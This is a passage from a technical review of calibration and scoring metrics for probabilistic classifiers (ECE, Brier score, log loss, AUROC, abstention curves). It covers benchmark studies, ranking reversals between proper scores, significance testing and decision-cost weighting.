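Like correctness scoring, ECE uses only the confidence in the top answer, so it misses errors in the probabilities of the other classes. Suppose a model gives cat, dog and fox probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for every image in a set, but the true frequencies are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Its top answer, "cat", is right 60% of the time, so its ECE is zero, but the calibration term of its multi-class Brier score is 0.08.

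Class-wise calibration errors check each class's probabilities separately, so they would detect the error in the animal example. However, they can still be zero when the full predictive distribution is wrong. For a ten-class model that can output every possible distribution, Gruber and Buettner prove that there are data on which ECE and the class-wise errors are all zero, while the root mean squared distance between the predicted and true distributions is at least 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.41. This is a constructed extreme and does not show how large the discrepancy is in ordinary benchmarks.

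### Proper calibration errors

Gruber and Buettner call the calibration term of a proper score a proper calibration error (CE) and propose using it to measure calibration. They note that no unbiased estimate of CE exists in general, so they use an upper bound. Write O for the true distribution of outcomes among all cases that receive the same report, and h for the lowest entropy that any distribution can have. The expected score is the average entropy of O plus CE. The average entropy of O is at least h, so

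CE ≤ expected score − h.

For both log loss and the Brier score, h is zero because an outcome known with certainty has no entropy. The bound on calibration error is therefore the expected score, and the mean score on a test set is an unbiased estimate of it. For method B, the log loss bound is 0.400 and the calibration error is 0.064, so the bound is loose, as the Brier bound was.

The bound is more useful for measuring the effect of recalibration. Any recalibration that never maps two different reports to the same value, such as temperature scaling, changes the expected score by exactly as much as it changes CE. For example, correcting B's confidences to 1.0 and 0.6 lowers both its Brier score and its calibration error by 0.01. Changing both confidences to 0.8 instead merges the two groups and makes B identical to method A. Its calibration error falls to zero, so its ECE would improve, but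 its Brier score rises from 0.13 to 0.16.

Gruber and Buettner tested the common calibration measures by recomputing them on test sets of different sizes, using published outputs from image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Most of the measures changed as the test set grew. Only the square root of the Brier score, which they proposed, and a measure based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares cumulative distributions and needs no bins, stayed stable. They then measured how much recalibration improved each network. On small test sets, the common measures generally showed a smaller improvement, and some showed calibration getting worse. Only the root Brier score was stable in every setting.

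This is good evidence that ECE values from test sets of different sizes are not comparable. It is weaker evidence for the root Brier score, because a measure can be stable without measuring calibration well. Once the square root is taken, the change in the score also no longer equals the change in calibration error. When B's two confidences are corrected, its root calibration error falls from 0.1 to 0, but its root Brier score falls only from 0.361 to 0.346. Differences in the ordinary Brier score are therefore safer for measuring recalibration.

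The approach also works for numerical predictions. Gruber and Buettner trained a network to predict a mean and a variance for the sale price of each residential building, and recalibrated the variances using a proper score. At the end of training, the mean squared error was 2.57. Recalibration raised the average predicted variance from 0.82, which was far too low, to 3.32, which was slightly too high.

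### AUROC

To compute AUROC, a benchmark pairs every correct answer with every wrong one and finds the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, counting each tie as half. Method B has 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, which make 1,600 pairs. The wrong answers are all at 0.7. The 50 correct answers at 0.9 have higher confidence in 1,000 pairs, and the 30 correct answers at 0.7 tie in the other 600. B's AUROC is therefore (1,000 + 300)/1,600, or 0.8125. Method A's AUROC is 0.5, the same as for random confidence values, because all its pairs are ties.

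AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. If B's confidence values were 0.02 and 0.01 instead of 0.9 and 0.7, its AUROC would still be 0.8125, but its ECE would rise to 0.785.

Ranking the answers correctly is enough for people who use confidence only to filter them. Someone who accepts all answers above a threshold and checks the rest can set the threshold at 0.8 for the original values or 0.015 for the tiny ones. Either way, they accept the same 50 answers, all of them correct. Calibration makes no difference if they choose the threshold from labelled examples or from the number of answers they have time to check. But it matters if they base the threshold on how much harm an error would do, because they then need to know how likely each answer is to be correct.

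AUROC also does not measure accuracy. Suppose method D matches B except on 20 of the questions that B got right with confidence 0.9. D gets these wrong with confidence 0.1. D's accuracy is only 60%, but its AUROC is 0.875, higher than B's, because the additional errors are easy to detect.

### Precision-recall area

When errors are rare, AUROC can be high even if most flagged answers are correct. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are wrong, and a threshold flags 90 of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones. This separation corresponds to a high AUROC, but the flagged group includes 990 correct answers, so only about 8% of it is wrong.

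A precision-recall curve shows this problem. Precision is the fraction of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the fraction of all wrong answers that are flagged. The area under the curve is the average precision over all levels of recall. It is 0.2 for method A and 0.4 for method B.

The area depends on how common errors are. Random confidence values give an area about equal to the error rate, so a method with 60% accuracy that orders its answers at random scores about 0.4. The measure is therefore unsuitable for comparing methods with different accuracy, unless the benchmark also reports the random baseline for each one. The area also changes if researchers treat correct answers, rather than errors, as the cases to find.

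### Accuracy-coverage and risk-coverage curves

Coverage is the fraction of cases a model answers when it abstains on those with the lowest confidence. An accuracy-coverage curve shows the accuracy of the remaining answers at each level of coverage. Method A's expected accuracy is 80% at every level, because its confidence values provide no basis for choosing which answers to drop. Method B's accuracy is 100% up to a coverage of 50%, then falls gradually to 80% as less confident answers are included.

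The area under this curve (AUAC) is the average accuracy over all levels of coverage. A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate instead of the accuracy, so the area under it is one minus the AUAC.

The AUAC also depends on overall accuracy, so some researchers correct for that. One corrected measure, E-AURC, is the AUAC the same answers would have if every correct answer ranked above every wrong one, minus the actual AUAC. Another, rAULC, is usually the improvement over random abstention divided by the largest improvement possible at that accuracy. The table compares methods A, B and D on all these measures.

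| Measure | Better values | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Higher | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| ECE | Lower | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Correctness Brier score | Lower | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| AUROC | Higher | 0.5 | 0.8125 | 0.875 |
| AUAC | Higher | 0.800 | 0.939 | 0.852 |
| E-AURC | Lower | 0.179 | 0.040 | 0.055 |
| rAULC | Higher | 0 | 0.777 | 0.821 |

D does better than B on AUROC and rAULC but worse on AUAC and E-AURC. rAULC and E-AURC disagree because rAULC corrects by dividing and E-AURC by subtracting. Both methods have the same Brier score for correctness, because the score penalizes a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.1 as much as a right answer with a confidence of 0.9. Someone who wants to find a model's mistakes might prefer D's confidence values, but B is the better choice for someone who wants as many correct answers as possible.

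### The 2024 comparison of nineteen methods

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested how far such choices affect real rankings. They reimplemented 19 uncertainty methods and evaluated them on 13 tasks, using ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they trained a pretrained ResNet-50 for 50 more passes through the data and left out one method because of memory and stability problems. On CIFAR-10, they trained a Wide ResNet from scratch. They ran each method with five random seeds and reported the mean, minimum and maximum.

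Twelve of the methods, such as ensembles and dropout, give several predictive distributions for each image or a distribution over them. Researchers can turn these into a single uncertainty value in many ways, such as taking the entropy of the average prediction or measuring how much the predictions disagree. The benchmark tested up to 14 of these formulas and generally used the best one for each method and task. This keeps a poor formula from holding a method back, but it also gives the twelve methods more chances to do well than methods with only one uncertainty value.

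On ImageNet, most methods had an AUROC for correctness within 0.014 of the baseline, an ordinary network trained with log loss. Newer methods did no better than deep ensembles or dropout. The exceptions were two evidential methods, EDL and PostNet, which train a network to output a distribution over possible class probabilities. Both had clearly higher AUROC than the baseline but were less accurate, and they lost this advantage when Mucsányi and colleagues required similar accuracy. EDL and PostNet did worse than the other methods on AUAC, much as method D does worse than B. Nearly all methods had an AUAC above 0.91, and only a few beat the baseline.

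Different methods did best on ECE. Temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation were no better than the baseline on AUROC but had much lower ECE. Both use held-out data to adjust the confidence values, which changes their order very little. Temperature scaling preserves the order when there are two classes but can change it slightly when there are more. For example, a model might assign the classes probabilities of (0.72, 0.14, 0.14) for one image and (0.70, 0.29, 0.01) for another. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become 0.53 and 0.57, so the second image now has the higher confidence.

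Mucsányi and colleagues chose training settings by AUROC for correctness on validation data, so their results do not show the best ECE or log loss that each method can achieve.

### How log loss and the Brier score compare with the other measures

The benchmark also scored confidence in the top answer with log loss. EDL did best on ImageNet, on the original images and at every level of alteration. On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble did best in all but one setting. This kind of score does not reward accuracy directly, so EDL's lead does not make it the best classifier.

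Mucsányi and colleagues then calculated the correlations between the measures across methods. On ImageNet, most pairs were only moderately correlated, but AUAC and accuracy were closely related. When they added further measures, including log loss and the Brier score for the class probabilities, most of these correlated more closely with accuracy and AUAC than with AUROC for correctness. This fits the strong correlation that Ashukha and colleagues had found between log-likelihood and accuracy. The two corrected measures of abstention differed as they had in the example of methods B and D, with rAULC having a correlation of 0.98 with AUROC for correctness and E-AURC staying close to AUAC.

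The table shows how similarly each measure ranked the methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order on both, and 0 means no relationship.

| Measure | Rank correlation between the datasets |
|---|---|
| ECE | 0.659 |
| AUAC | 0.581 |
| rAULC | 0.554 |
| AUROC for correctness | 0.503 |
| Log loss for class probabilities | 0.484 |
| E-AURC | 0.482 |
| Log loss for correctness | 0.445 |
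| Brier score for class probabilities | 0.426 |
| AUROC for detecting altered images | 0.368 |
| AUROC for detecting ambiguous images | 0.290 |
| Accuracy | 0.263 |
| Brier score for correctness | 0.193 |
| Correlation with human disagreement | 0.013 |

Nine of the thirteen values are below 0.5, and the best method changed on nine measures. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use CIFAR-10 results to predict performance on ImageNet. The table supports that advice, but it does not show that the images alone caused the changes, because the network and training procedure also differed. Many methods had nearly equal scores, so small random differences could have changed their order.

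Distribution shift also affected the two datasets differently. On the most heavily altered ImageNet images, accuracy fell below 25%, but AUROC for correctness hardly changed. AUAC fell along with accuracy, although the gain from abstaining grew. On CIFAR-10, AUROC fell with accuracy. ECE was also stable on ImageNet and much less stable on CIFAR-10, but that comparison used only the mildest alterations, so it does not contradict Ovadia and colleagues, who found substantial calibration errors on ImageNet across all five levels of alteration.

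### Aleatoric and epistemic estimates

The benchmark mainly tested whether methods can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A common formula uses several predictive distributions for the same image. It takes their average entropy as the aleatoric part, and the entropy of the averaged distribution minus that average as the epistemic part. This difference measures how much the predictions disagree.

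If two networks both give an event a probability of 0.5, the aleatoric part is 0.693 and the epistemic part is zero. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the aleatoric part is 0.325 and the epistemic part is 0.368. The formula can therefore, in principle, distinguish an ambiguous image from one on which the networks disagree.

In practice, the two estimates were strongly correlated. On ImageNet, their rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods that allow the calculation, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve. Another formula, based on a different way of splitting the expected loss, gave similar results.

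Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also less common in ImageNet's training data, so models know less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated the unavoidable part by comparing the epistemic estimates with disagreement among human labellers, and found a correlation of at most 0.45. They argue that flaws in the formulas cause the rest.

They also tested each kind of uncertainty separately. For aleatoric uncertainty, they checked whether a method was less certain about images that human labellers disagreed on. For nearly all methods, the rank correlation between uncertainty and disagreement was between 0.37 and 0.46. For epistemic uncertainty, they mixed original and altered ImageNet images and checked whether a method assigned higher uncertainty to the altered ones. This is only a proxy, because an alteration such as blur can also make an image more ambiguous.

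The Mahalanobis method, which compares an image's internal representation with those of the training classes, was best at detecting the altered images. But it had been trained on examples altered at exactly the same strength, and its lead disappeared at the next strength up. Its uncertainty estimates were unrelated to human disagreement and had a correlation of only 0.15 with the baseline's. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore suggest combining two specialised methods, one for each kind of uncertainty, instead of splitting the output of one method. The formula's aleatoric part was almost always better than its epistemic part at detecting altered images, contrary to the usual interpretation of the two parts.

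The benchmark used fully trained models, whose epistemic uncertainty may already be low. In a follow-up study, de Jong and colleagues trained models on less data, and Mucsányi and colleagues repeated part of that study on CIFAR-10. When they increased the training data from 10% to 100% of the training set, the deep ensemble's average epistemic estimate fell from 0.161 to 0.037, as expected. Its aleatoric estimate also fell, from 0.235 to 0.084, although more training data cannot make the test images less ambiguous. Both estimates fell for most of the other methods too. This extends the finding to models trained on little data, but only on CIFAR-10, and the whole benchmark covers only image classification.

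## Why different scores rank methods differently

Every strictly proper score ranks the true distribution as the best forecast. But the methods in a benchmark all produce forecasts that are wrong to some degree, and properness does not determine how a score ranks two wrong forecasts. Two strictly proper scores can therefore rank the same two methods in opposite orders, even with unlimited test data.

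### Different distances from the truth

The entropy is the same for every method, so ranking methods by expected loss gives the same order as ranking them by their divergence from the true distribution. Each score has its own divergence, so different scores can rank the same methods differently.

Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a Strictly Proper Scoring Rule*, use a formula that makes the differences visible for binary events. Each proper score has a weight function w(t), which sets how much errors around the probability t count. If the report is q, the loss is the integral of (1 − t)w(t) from q to 1 when the event occurs, and the integral of t w(t) from 0 to q when it does not. Averaging these with the true probability a, and subtracting the value at q = a, gives

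d(q, a) = ∫ (t − a) w(t) dt, taken from a to q.

A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, and a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) gives log loss. The log loss weight is 4 at t = 0.5 and about 101 at t = 0.01, so log loss penalizes a small error near 0.01 about 25 times as much as an equal error near 0.5. The Brier score penalizes both errors equally.

If two reports are both too high or both too low, every strictly proper score ranks the report nearer the truth first, because the integral for the farther one covers the same range and more. A reversal on a single event therefore requires one report on each side of the truth, as with the earlier reports of 0.5 and 0.9 for a true probability of 0.71. For example, if the truth is 0.7, an overconfident report has a better expected Brier score than a report of 0.6 if it is below 0.8, but a better expected log loss only if it is below about 0.789. Machete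 proves that a range of disagreement like this exists for any binary event with unequally likely outcomes. The scores can disagree even when one report is much nearer the truth. If the truth is 0.1, a report of 0.001 is about half as far away as a report of 0.3 and has the better expected Brier score but the worse expected log loss.

Averaging over many events makes reversals easier, because two methods can make their errors on different events. Suppose half of the events have a true probability of 0.5 and the other half 0.1. One method reports 0.55 for the first half and is exactly right on the second. Another is exactly right on the first half and reports 0.14 for the second. Although both methods' errors are small, the first has the worse excess Brier score (0.00125 against 0.0008) but the better excess log loss (0.0025 against 0.0036).

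### A reversal on 100 cases

Large mistakes can also reverse a ranking. For example, two new methods, C and D (unrelated to the earlier C and D), might be tested on 100 binary cases. C gives the true outcome a probability of 0.9 in 99 cases and 0.000001 in the remaining one. D gives it 0.8 every time.

| Score | C | D | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log loss | 0.242 | 0.223 | D |
| Mean Brier score | 0.0199 | 0.04 | C |
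| Mean log loss with a floor of 0.001 | 0.173 | 0.223 | C |

Method C does better than the other method on 99 cases and much worse on one. Under the Brier score, C gains 0.03 on each good case and loses 0.96 on the bad one, so 32 good cases offset the loss. Under log loss, C gains 0.118 on each good case and loses 13.6 on the bad one, so offsetting the loss would take about 115 good cases. Because C has 99, it ranks higher than the other method under the Brier score but lower under log loss.

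Clipping at 0.001 reduces the number needed to 57, which puts C ahead on both scores. Any floor above about 0.000007 has this effect. A reader who sees only "log loss" in a table, without the floor, therefore cannot tell which of these two methods the benchmark would put first. (Clipping can also cost log loss its properness, as explained earlier.)

### Ten forecasters of world events

Merkle and Steyvers looked for such reversals in real forecasts from a website where members of the public estimated the probability of world events, such as a change of leader or a new conflict. More than 1,000 people made forecasts on over 200 problems, but they chose which problems to answer, so few answered the same ones. For a fair comparison, Merkle and Steyvers selected ten people who had all answered the same 21 yes-or-no problems.

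They scored these people with the beta family of proper scores, which has the weight function

w(t) = t^(α−1) (1 − t)^(β−1).

Setting α and β to 0 gives log loss, and setting both to 1 gives the Brier score, apart from a constant factor. As both grow together, the score approaches the error rate. If α is larger than β, errors in high-probability forecasts count more. The table lists the ten people from best to worst on log loss.

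| Forecaster | Log loss | Rank by log loss | Brier score | Rank by Brier score | Rank with α = 9 and β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.17 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 0.58 | 2 | 0.20 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 3 | 0.09 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 4 | 0.23 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 0.78 | 5 | 0.15 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 6 | 0.31 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 7 | 0.31 | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 8 | 0.21 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 9 | 0.20 | 5 | 6 |
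| 1 | 1.08 | 10 | 0.16 | 3 | 3 |

The rank correlation between the Brier score and log loss is only 0.15. Forecaster 1 falls from third place under the Brier score to last under log loss because this person often gave extreme probabilities and was sometimes wrong. Seven of the ten forecasters had a log loss above 0.693, so they would have had a better log loss by answering 50% every time.

The correlation of 0.15 is unreliable because it is based on only ten forecasters, a limitation Merkle and Steyvers point out. Leaving out forecaster 1 raises the correlation to 0.38, and a rough 95% interval for the original figure runs from about −0.5 to 0.7.

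The second analysis compared the average of everyone's forecasts with the individual forecasts of 624 people who had each answered at least eight problems. Under the Brier score, the average beat 519 of them, or 83%. Under a score with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, which heavily penalises low probabilities for events that occur, it beat only 333, or 53%. The average forecast was good at predicting that nothing would change but did badly when something did. However, whenever α and β were equal, as they are for log loss and the Brier score, the average beat just over 80% of people. The two common scores therefore gave similar overall results in this larger sample, although they may have differed on which individuals the average beat.

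Merkle and Steyvers conclude that the ratio α/(α + β) matters most. It reflects how serious false alarms are relative to missed events. When they fixed the ratio at a value between 0.2 and 0.8, the specific values of α and β had fairly little effect on the results. They acknowledge that this guide is not foolproof, and their own table includes an exception in which log loss and the Brier score ranked the ten people very differently, even though both treat the two outcomes symmetrically.

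### Students and weather forecasters

Bickel found much closer agreement in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*. He used five years of midterm exams from a Stanford course, taken by 1,030 students. Each exam had 15 multiple-choice questions, and students gave a probability to each of the four possible answers. The course scored the exams by log loss. Bickel rescored them with the quadratic rule, which ranks people exactly as the Brier score does, and the rank correlation between the two sets of total scores was 0.991.

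Individual ranks can change a lot even when the correlation between two rankings is high. On an average question, one student in ten would have dropped by at least about 5% of the class under the quadratic rule, and on one question, one in ten would have dropped by at least 21%. Bickel also reanalysed a 1970 study by Staël von Holstein, who had concluded that the rules gave essentially the same rankings. Among 30 people forecasting the weather, the correlation between the quadratic rule and log loss was 0.876, but one person moved up 11 places under the quadratic rule.

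Bickel attributes these changes to the quadratic rule not being local when there are more than two outcomes. This doesn't explain the reversals among the ten forecasters, who answered only yes-or-no questions. Averaging over 21 questions caused those reversals, just as averaging causes the reversal between C and D.

In Bickel's simulations of groups of 200 people, the correlation between log loss and the quadratic rule fell from 1 with two outcomes to 0.956 with eight. He simulated only people who gave the correct answer at least as much probability as a uniform guess would. This leaves out the confident errors that affect log loss most, so the simulations probably understate how much rankings can change.

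He also warns that proper scoring rules are no longer proper if people care about their rank rather than their score, which applies to any leaderboard. Someone unlikely to win with honest probabilities may do better by exaggerating them and hoping to be lucky.

### From people to trained classifiers

Merkle and Steyvers's study of world events ranked people and did not train any classifiers, but later papers sometimes cite it as evidence about models. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) cites it as showing that scoring rules can rank the same models differently. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, describe it as a set of classification experiments.

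The mathematics of scoring is the same for human forecasters and machine-learning models, because a score depends only on the probabilities and the outcomes. The correlation of 0.15 from the human results doesn't carry over to models, because it depends on how often forecasters are confidently wrong. The table compares the human results with two rankings from Ovadia and colleagues' study of altered images. The correlations for those rankings are calculated from the median scores given earlier.

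| What was ranked | Number ranked | Possible outcomes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters of world events | 10 | 2 | 0.15 |
| Weather forecasters | 30 | 3 to 8 | 0.88 |
| Students, whole exam | 1,030 | 4 | 0.99 |
| Methods on altered CIFAR-10 images | 7 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Methods on altered ImageNet images | 6 | 1,000 | 0.94 |

The two image rankings suggest that log loss and the Brier score often rank neural networks similarly, although the rankings involve few methods and the same study found a reversal on its advertising data. The usual formula for a network's probabilities never gives exactly zero, and training on log loss discourages very low probabilities for the true class, at least on the training data.

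Scores that measure different things can disagree more. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* compares five classifiers on four measures: the Brier score, a measure of classification errors, and two measures of ranking quality. Each measure produced a different order. A random forest, for example, came second on the Brier score and last on one of the ranking measures. But the paper used a single split of the data, and the top two classifiers on that ranking measure scored 0.7343 and 0.7339, so another split could easily have produced different orders. The comparison did not include log loss.

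Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2023), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, provide a more direct comparison of the two proper scores. They invented a prediction method, AINET, which they did not expect to improve on existing ones, and compared it with logistic regression, two penalised versions of logistic regression, and a random forest. The simulations covered 128 scenarios with different amounts of data, numbers of predictors, correlations between predictors and rates of the predicted event. They planned to repeat each scenario 2,000 times, with new training data and 10,000 new test cases each time. They chose the Brier score in advance as their main measure and log loss as a secondary one.

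The two scores led to largely the same conclusions about AINET, which performed almost identically to one of the penalised methods. But log loss had much wider error bars in some scenarios. Pawel and colleagues attribute this to extreme predictions, which were common with the random forest and occasionally occurred with logistic regression. The random forest often gave probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, so models built from decision trees may resemble forecaster 1 more than neural networks do. The wider error bars did little harm because there were enough repetitions, but a benchmark with one test set and a few training runs is less protected from this noise.

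### When a difference is real

To judge whether one method really beats another, we can subtract their losses on each test case and look at the spread of the differences. If the differences have mean m and standard deviation s over n independent cases, the standard error of the mean is s/√n, and a rough 95% interval is m ± 2s/√n.

Pairing the losses makes the comparison more precise because hard cases tend to be hard for both methods. Suppose two classifiers' log losses each have a standard deviation of 1 over 1,000 images, and the losses have a correlation of 0.9. The standard error of the difference in mean loss is then 0.014. Ignoring the pairing would give 0.045, which would make a real difference of 0.03 look like noise.

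For C and D, the mean difference in log loss is 0.019 in D's favour, with a standard error of 0.137, so it provides almost no evidence that D is better. The mean difference in Brier score is 0.0201 in C's favour, with a standard error of 0.0099. This is just over two standard errors, but the two-standard-error rule is unreliable when one case accounts for most of the spread.

A bootstrap interval does not assume a bell-shaped distribution. Each repetition draws 100 cases at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference, keeping both methods' losses on each case together. The middle 95% of the results from thousands of repetitions form the interval. For log loss, the interval runs from 0.118 in C's favour to 0.294 in D's. For the Brier score, it runs from 0.0003 to 0.030, both in C's favour.

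Even the bootstrap is too optimistic, because it assumes C fails badly in exactly 1% of cases. One failure in 100 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%. C has the better expected log loss if its failure rate is below 0.86%, and the better expected Brier score if it is below 3.0%. Both thresholds fall within that range, so the test set is too small to settle either comparison.

These intervals account only for the choice of test cases. They show whether one trained network beats another, but retraining both with new random seeds could reverse the result. Suppose five runs of one method have log losses of 0.40, 0.41, 0.42, 0.43 and 0.44, and five runs of another have losses 0.01 higher. The difference between the two averages is 0.01, and so is its standard error, so the runs do not show which method is better. A larger test set would not help much if most of this variation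 comes from training.

Pawel and colleagues chose 2,000 repetitions to bring the standard error of the mean Brier score down to 0.0001. Their formula treats all 20 million test cases in a scenario as independent, but each group of 10,000 shares one trained model, so the true standard error may be larger than planned.

Small studies are more likely than large ones to find differences in the wrong direction and to exaggerate their size. A researcher can also make a favoured method appear to win by trying several seeds and reporting only the best runs, or by switching scores after seeing the results. Reporting all the runs and choosing the main score in advance prevent this.

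### What to inspect first

When log loss and the Brier score disagree, it helps to start by sorting the individual log losses from largest to smallest. If removing a handful of cases makes the two scores agree, those cases are worth checking for wrong labels, though some may be real failures that matter to users. Recalculating log loss with a different probability floor also helps, because a ranking that changes with the floor depends on an arbitrary setting.

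Published tables rarely include individual losses, but readers can sometimes infer from the averages that a method made very confident errors. With two classes, always reporting a probability of 0.5 gives a log loss of 0.693 and a Brier score of 0.25. A method with a clearly better Brier score than this but a much worse log loss has probably made some of these errors. Forecaster 1, with a Brier score of 0.16 and a log loss of 1.08, fits this pattern.

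If no small group of cases explains the disagreement, the next step is to group the cases by predicted probability, since one method may be better on rare events and the other on uncertain ones. With three or more classes, the methods may also differ in how they spread probability over the wrong classes, which affects only the Brier score. If the intervals for the difference between the methods include zero on both scores, the disagreement may be due to chance, and more test cases or training runs will help more than a third score.

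## The decision costs that each score assumes

People use predicted probabilities to make decisions, and some wrong decisions cost more than others. For a yes-or-no event, every proper score is an average of decision costs, and the scores differ in how much weight they give each kind of decision.

### From one decision to a score

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. Treating a healthy patient is a false positive, and failing to treat a sick one is a false negative. Correct decisions cost nothing. Only the ratio of the two costs affects the choice, so we can scale them to add up to 1, with a false positive costing c and a false negative costing 1 − c. If a missed disease is nine times as costly as an unnecessary treatment, c is 0.1.

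If the model gives the disease a probability of q, the expected cost is (1 − q)c for treating and q(1 − c) for not treating. Treating has the lower expected cost when q > c, so the cost of a false positive is also the threshold for treating. A doctor who follows this rule incurs a cost of 1 − c if the patient is sick and q ≤ c, and a cost of c if the patient is healthy and q > c.

A benchmark's organisers usually do not know c, but they can average the cost over all possible values with a weight w(c). The average cost is

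∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, taken from q to 1, if the event occurs, and

∫ c w(c) dc, taken from 0 to q, if it does not.

With a constant weight of 2, the integrals are (1 − q)² and q², which is the Brier score. With a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), the first becomes the integral of 1/c from q to 1, or −log q, and the second becomes −log(1 − q), which is log loss. The error rate puts all its weight on c = 0.5. Each mistake there costs 0.5, so a weight of 2 makes every mistake count as 1. Merkle and Steyvers's weight function, which sets how much errors around each probability count, therefore also sets how much each decision counts.

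Any non-negative weights yield a proper score, because the true probability leads to the best decision on average at every threshold. The score is strictly proper if every range of thresholds has some weight. As noted earlier, accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, although Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) state in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* that it is not proper.

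Schneider and colleagues cite Savage (1971) and Schervish (1989) for the general result, and Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) for the weights behind log loss, the Brier score and accuracy. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, trace the idea back to 1966 and loosely compare it to building a complicated signal out of simple waves. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) includes a numerical check for log loss in a simulation of betting with combined forecasts. For a simple average of the forecasts, the excess loss was 0.0891 bits per round whether calculated from the bets or from the weighted decision costs.

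The result assumes that people act when the predicted probability exceeds c. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) shows that, under equal weighting, the Brier score equals the expected cost only when people set the threshold this way. Someone who tunes the threshold on labelled data may incur a lower cost than the score implies.

The weights also explain how a method can have a better score but lead to worse decisions for some users. In an earlier example, method A gave every answer a confidence of 0.8, while method C gave confidences of 0.99 and 0.85. C had the better Brier score, but A was better for a user with a threshold of 0.83. C leads to higher costs than A at thresholds between 0.8 and 0.85, which adds 0.0025 to its Brier score relative to A's, and to lower costs between 0.85 and 0.99, which subtracts 0.0112.

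### What counts as equal weighting

The Brier score gives equal weight to equal ranges of c. Log loss gives equal weight to equal ranges of log(c/(1 − c)), so a rise in the cost ratio from 1 to 10 counts as much as a rise from 10 to 100. The table shows how much weight each score gives to different ratios of the cost of a missed event to the cost of a false alarm. Log loss has infinite total weight, so its column gives amounts instead of shares of the total. The last column is for a metric that Schneider and colleagues propose, described below.

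| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Brier score | Log loss | Proposed metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 50% | unlimited | 0.6% |
| 1 to 10 | 40.9% | 2.30 | 73.0% |
| 10 to 100 | 8.1% | 2.30 | 25.9% |
| Above 100 | 1.0% | unlimited | 0.5% |

Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, use a different scale, on which weighting all thresholds equally yields log loss. They set the cost of a false positive to 1/(1 − c) and the cost of a false negative to 1/c. The threshold is still c, but both costs are 1/(c(1 − c)) times as large as before. On this scale, the Brier score gives most weight to thresholds near 0.5 and very little to those near 0 or 1.

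The two scales assign different total costs to a decision with an extreme threshold. If a false alarm costs €1 and a miss costs €999, the threshold c is 0.001. Scaling the costs to add up to 1 reduces the cost of the false alarm to a tenth of a cent and gives the decision the same weight as one where each error costs 50 cents. If decisions with very unequal costs tend to have higher total costs, the extra weight log loss gives them is reasonable.

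A decision threshold affects a method's excess loss only if it lies between the predicted probability and the true one, since otherwise both lead to the same decision. Schneider and colleagues call the weights that log loss puts on thresholds pathological because they grow without limit near 0 and 1, where one kind of error carries almost no penalty and always making the same choice is good enough. But these extreme thresholds do not affect the ranking if every true and predicted probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. For rare events such as earthquakes, the decision can be difficult even at a threshold of 0.001.

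### Decision-alignment

Schneider and colleagues define a metric as decision-aligned with a family of decisions if it ranks predictions, including ties, exactly as their average cost would under some fixed set of weights. The metric can differ from that average as long as, for any given labels, a strictly increasing function turns one into the other. Log loss, the Brier score and accuracy are aligned with yes-or-no decisions under the weights derived above.

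No choice of weights aligns ECE, the binned gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, with these decisions. The total cost of separate decisions is a sum with one term per patient, so whether changing one patient's prediction lowers the cost does not depend on the predictions for other patients, but whether it lowers ECE can. Suppose a bin from 0.7 to 0.8 contains four patients, three of whom are sick, and a method raises its prediction for one patient from 0.72 to 0.78. If the other three predictions average 0.76, the gap in the bin rises from 0 to 0.015. If they average 0.74, the gap falls from 0.015 to 0.

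Measures based on ranking, such as error-detection AUROC and the area under the retention curve, fail for the same reason, because a prediction's rank depends on all the other predictions. However, this result applies to all possible predictions and may not hold for a narrower class. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) cite Hand's finding that, for a calibrated classifier, the ordinary AUC does correspond to an average of decision costs, though they describe the weights in that average as undesirable.

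Some decisions do depend on the whole ranking. In top-k selection, someone picks the k cases with the highest predicted probabilities, such as the ten most promising items in a catalogue, and benefits from each positive case among them. None of the metrics that Schneider and colleagues studied is aligned with this task. Their proof uses a test set with no positive cases, so every selection is worth zero. An aligned metric would have to give all predictions the same score, but log loss still scores a prediction of 0.25 better than one of 0.75. The proof shows that the match is not exact, but it does not show how often ranking predictions by metric and by benefit gives different results on ordinary data.

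They add that accuracy is aligned with top-k selection when k equals the number of cases. This appears to be a mistake, because selecting every case gives all methods the same result (the share of positive cases in the test set), even though their accuracies can differ.

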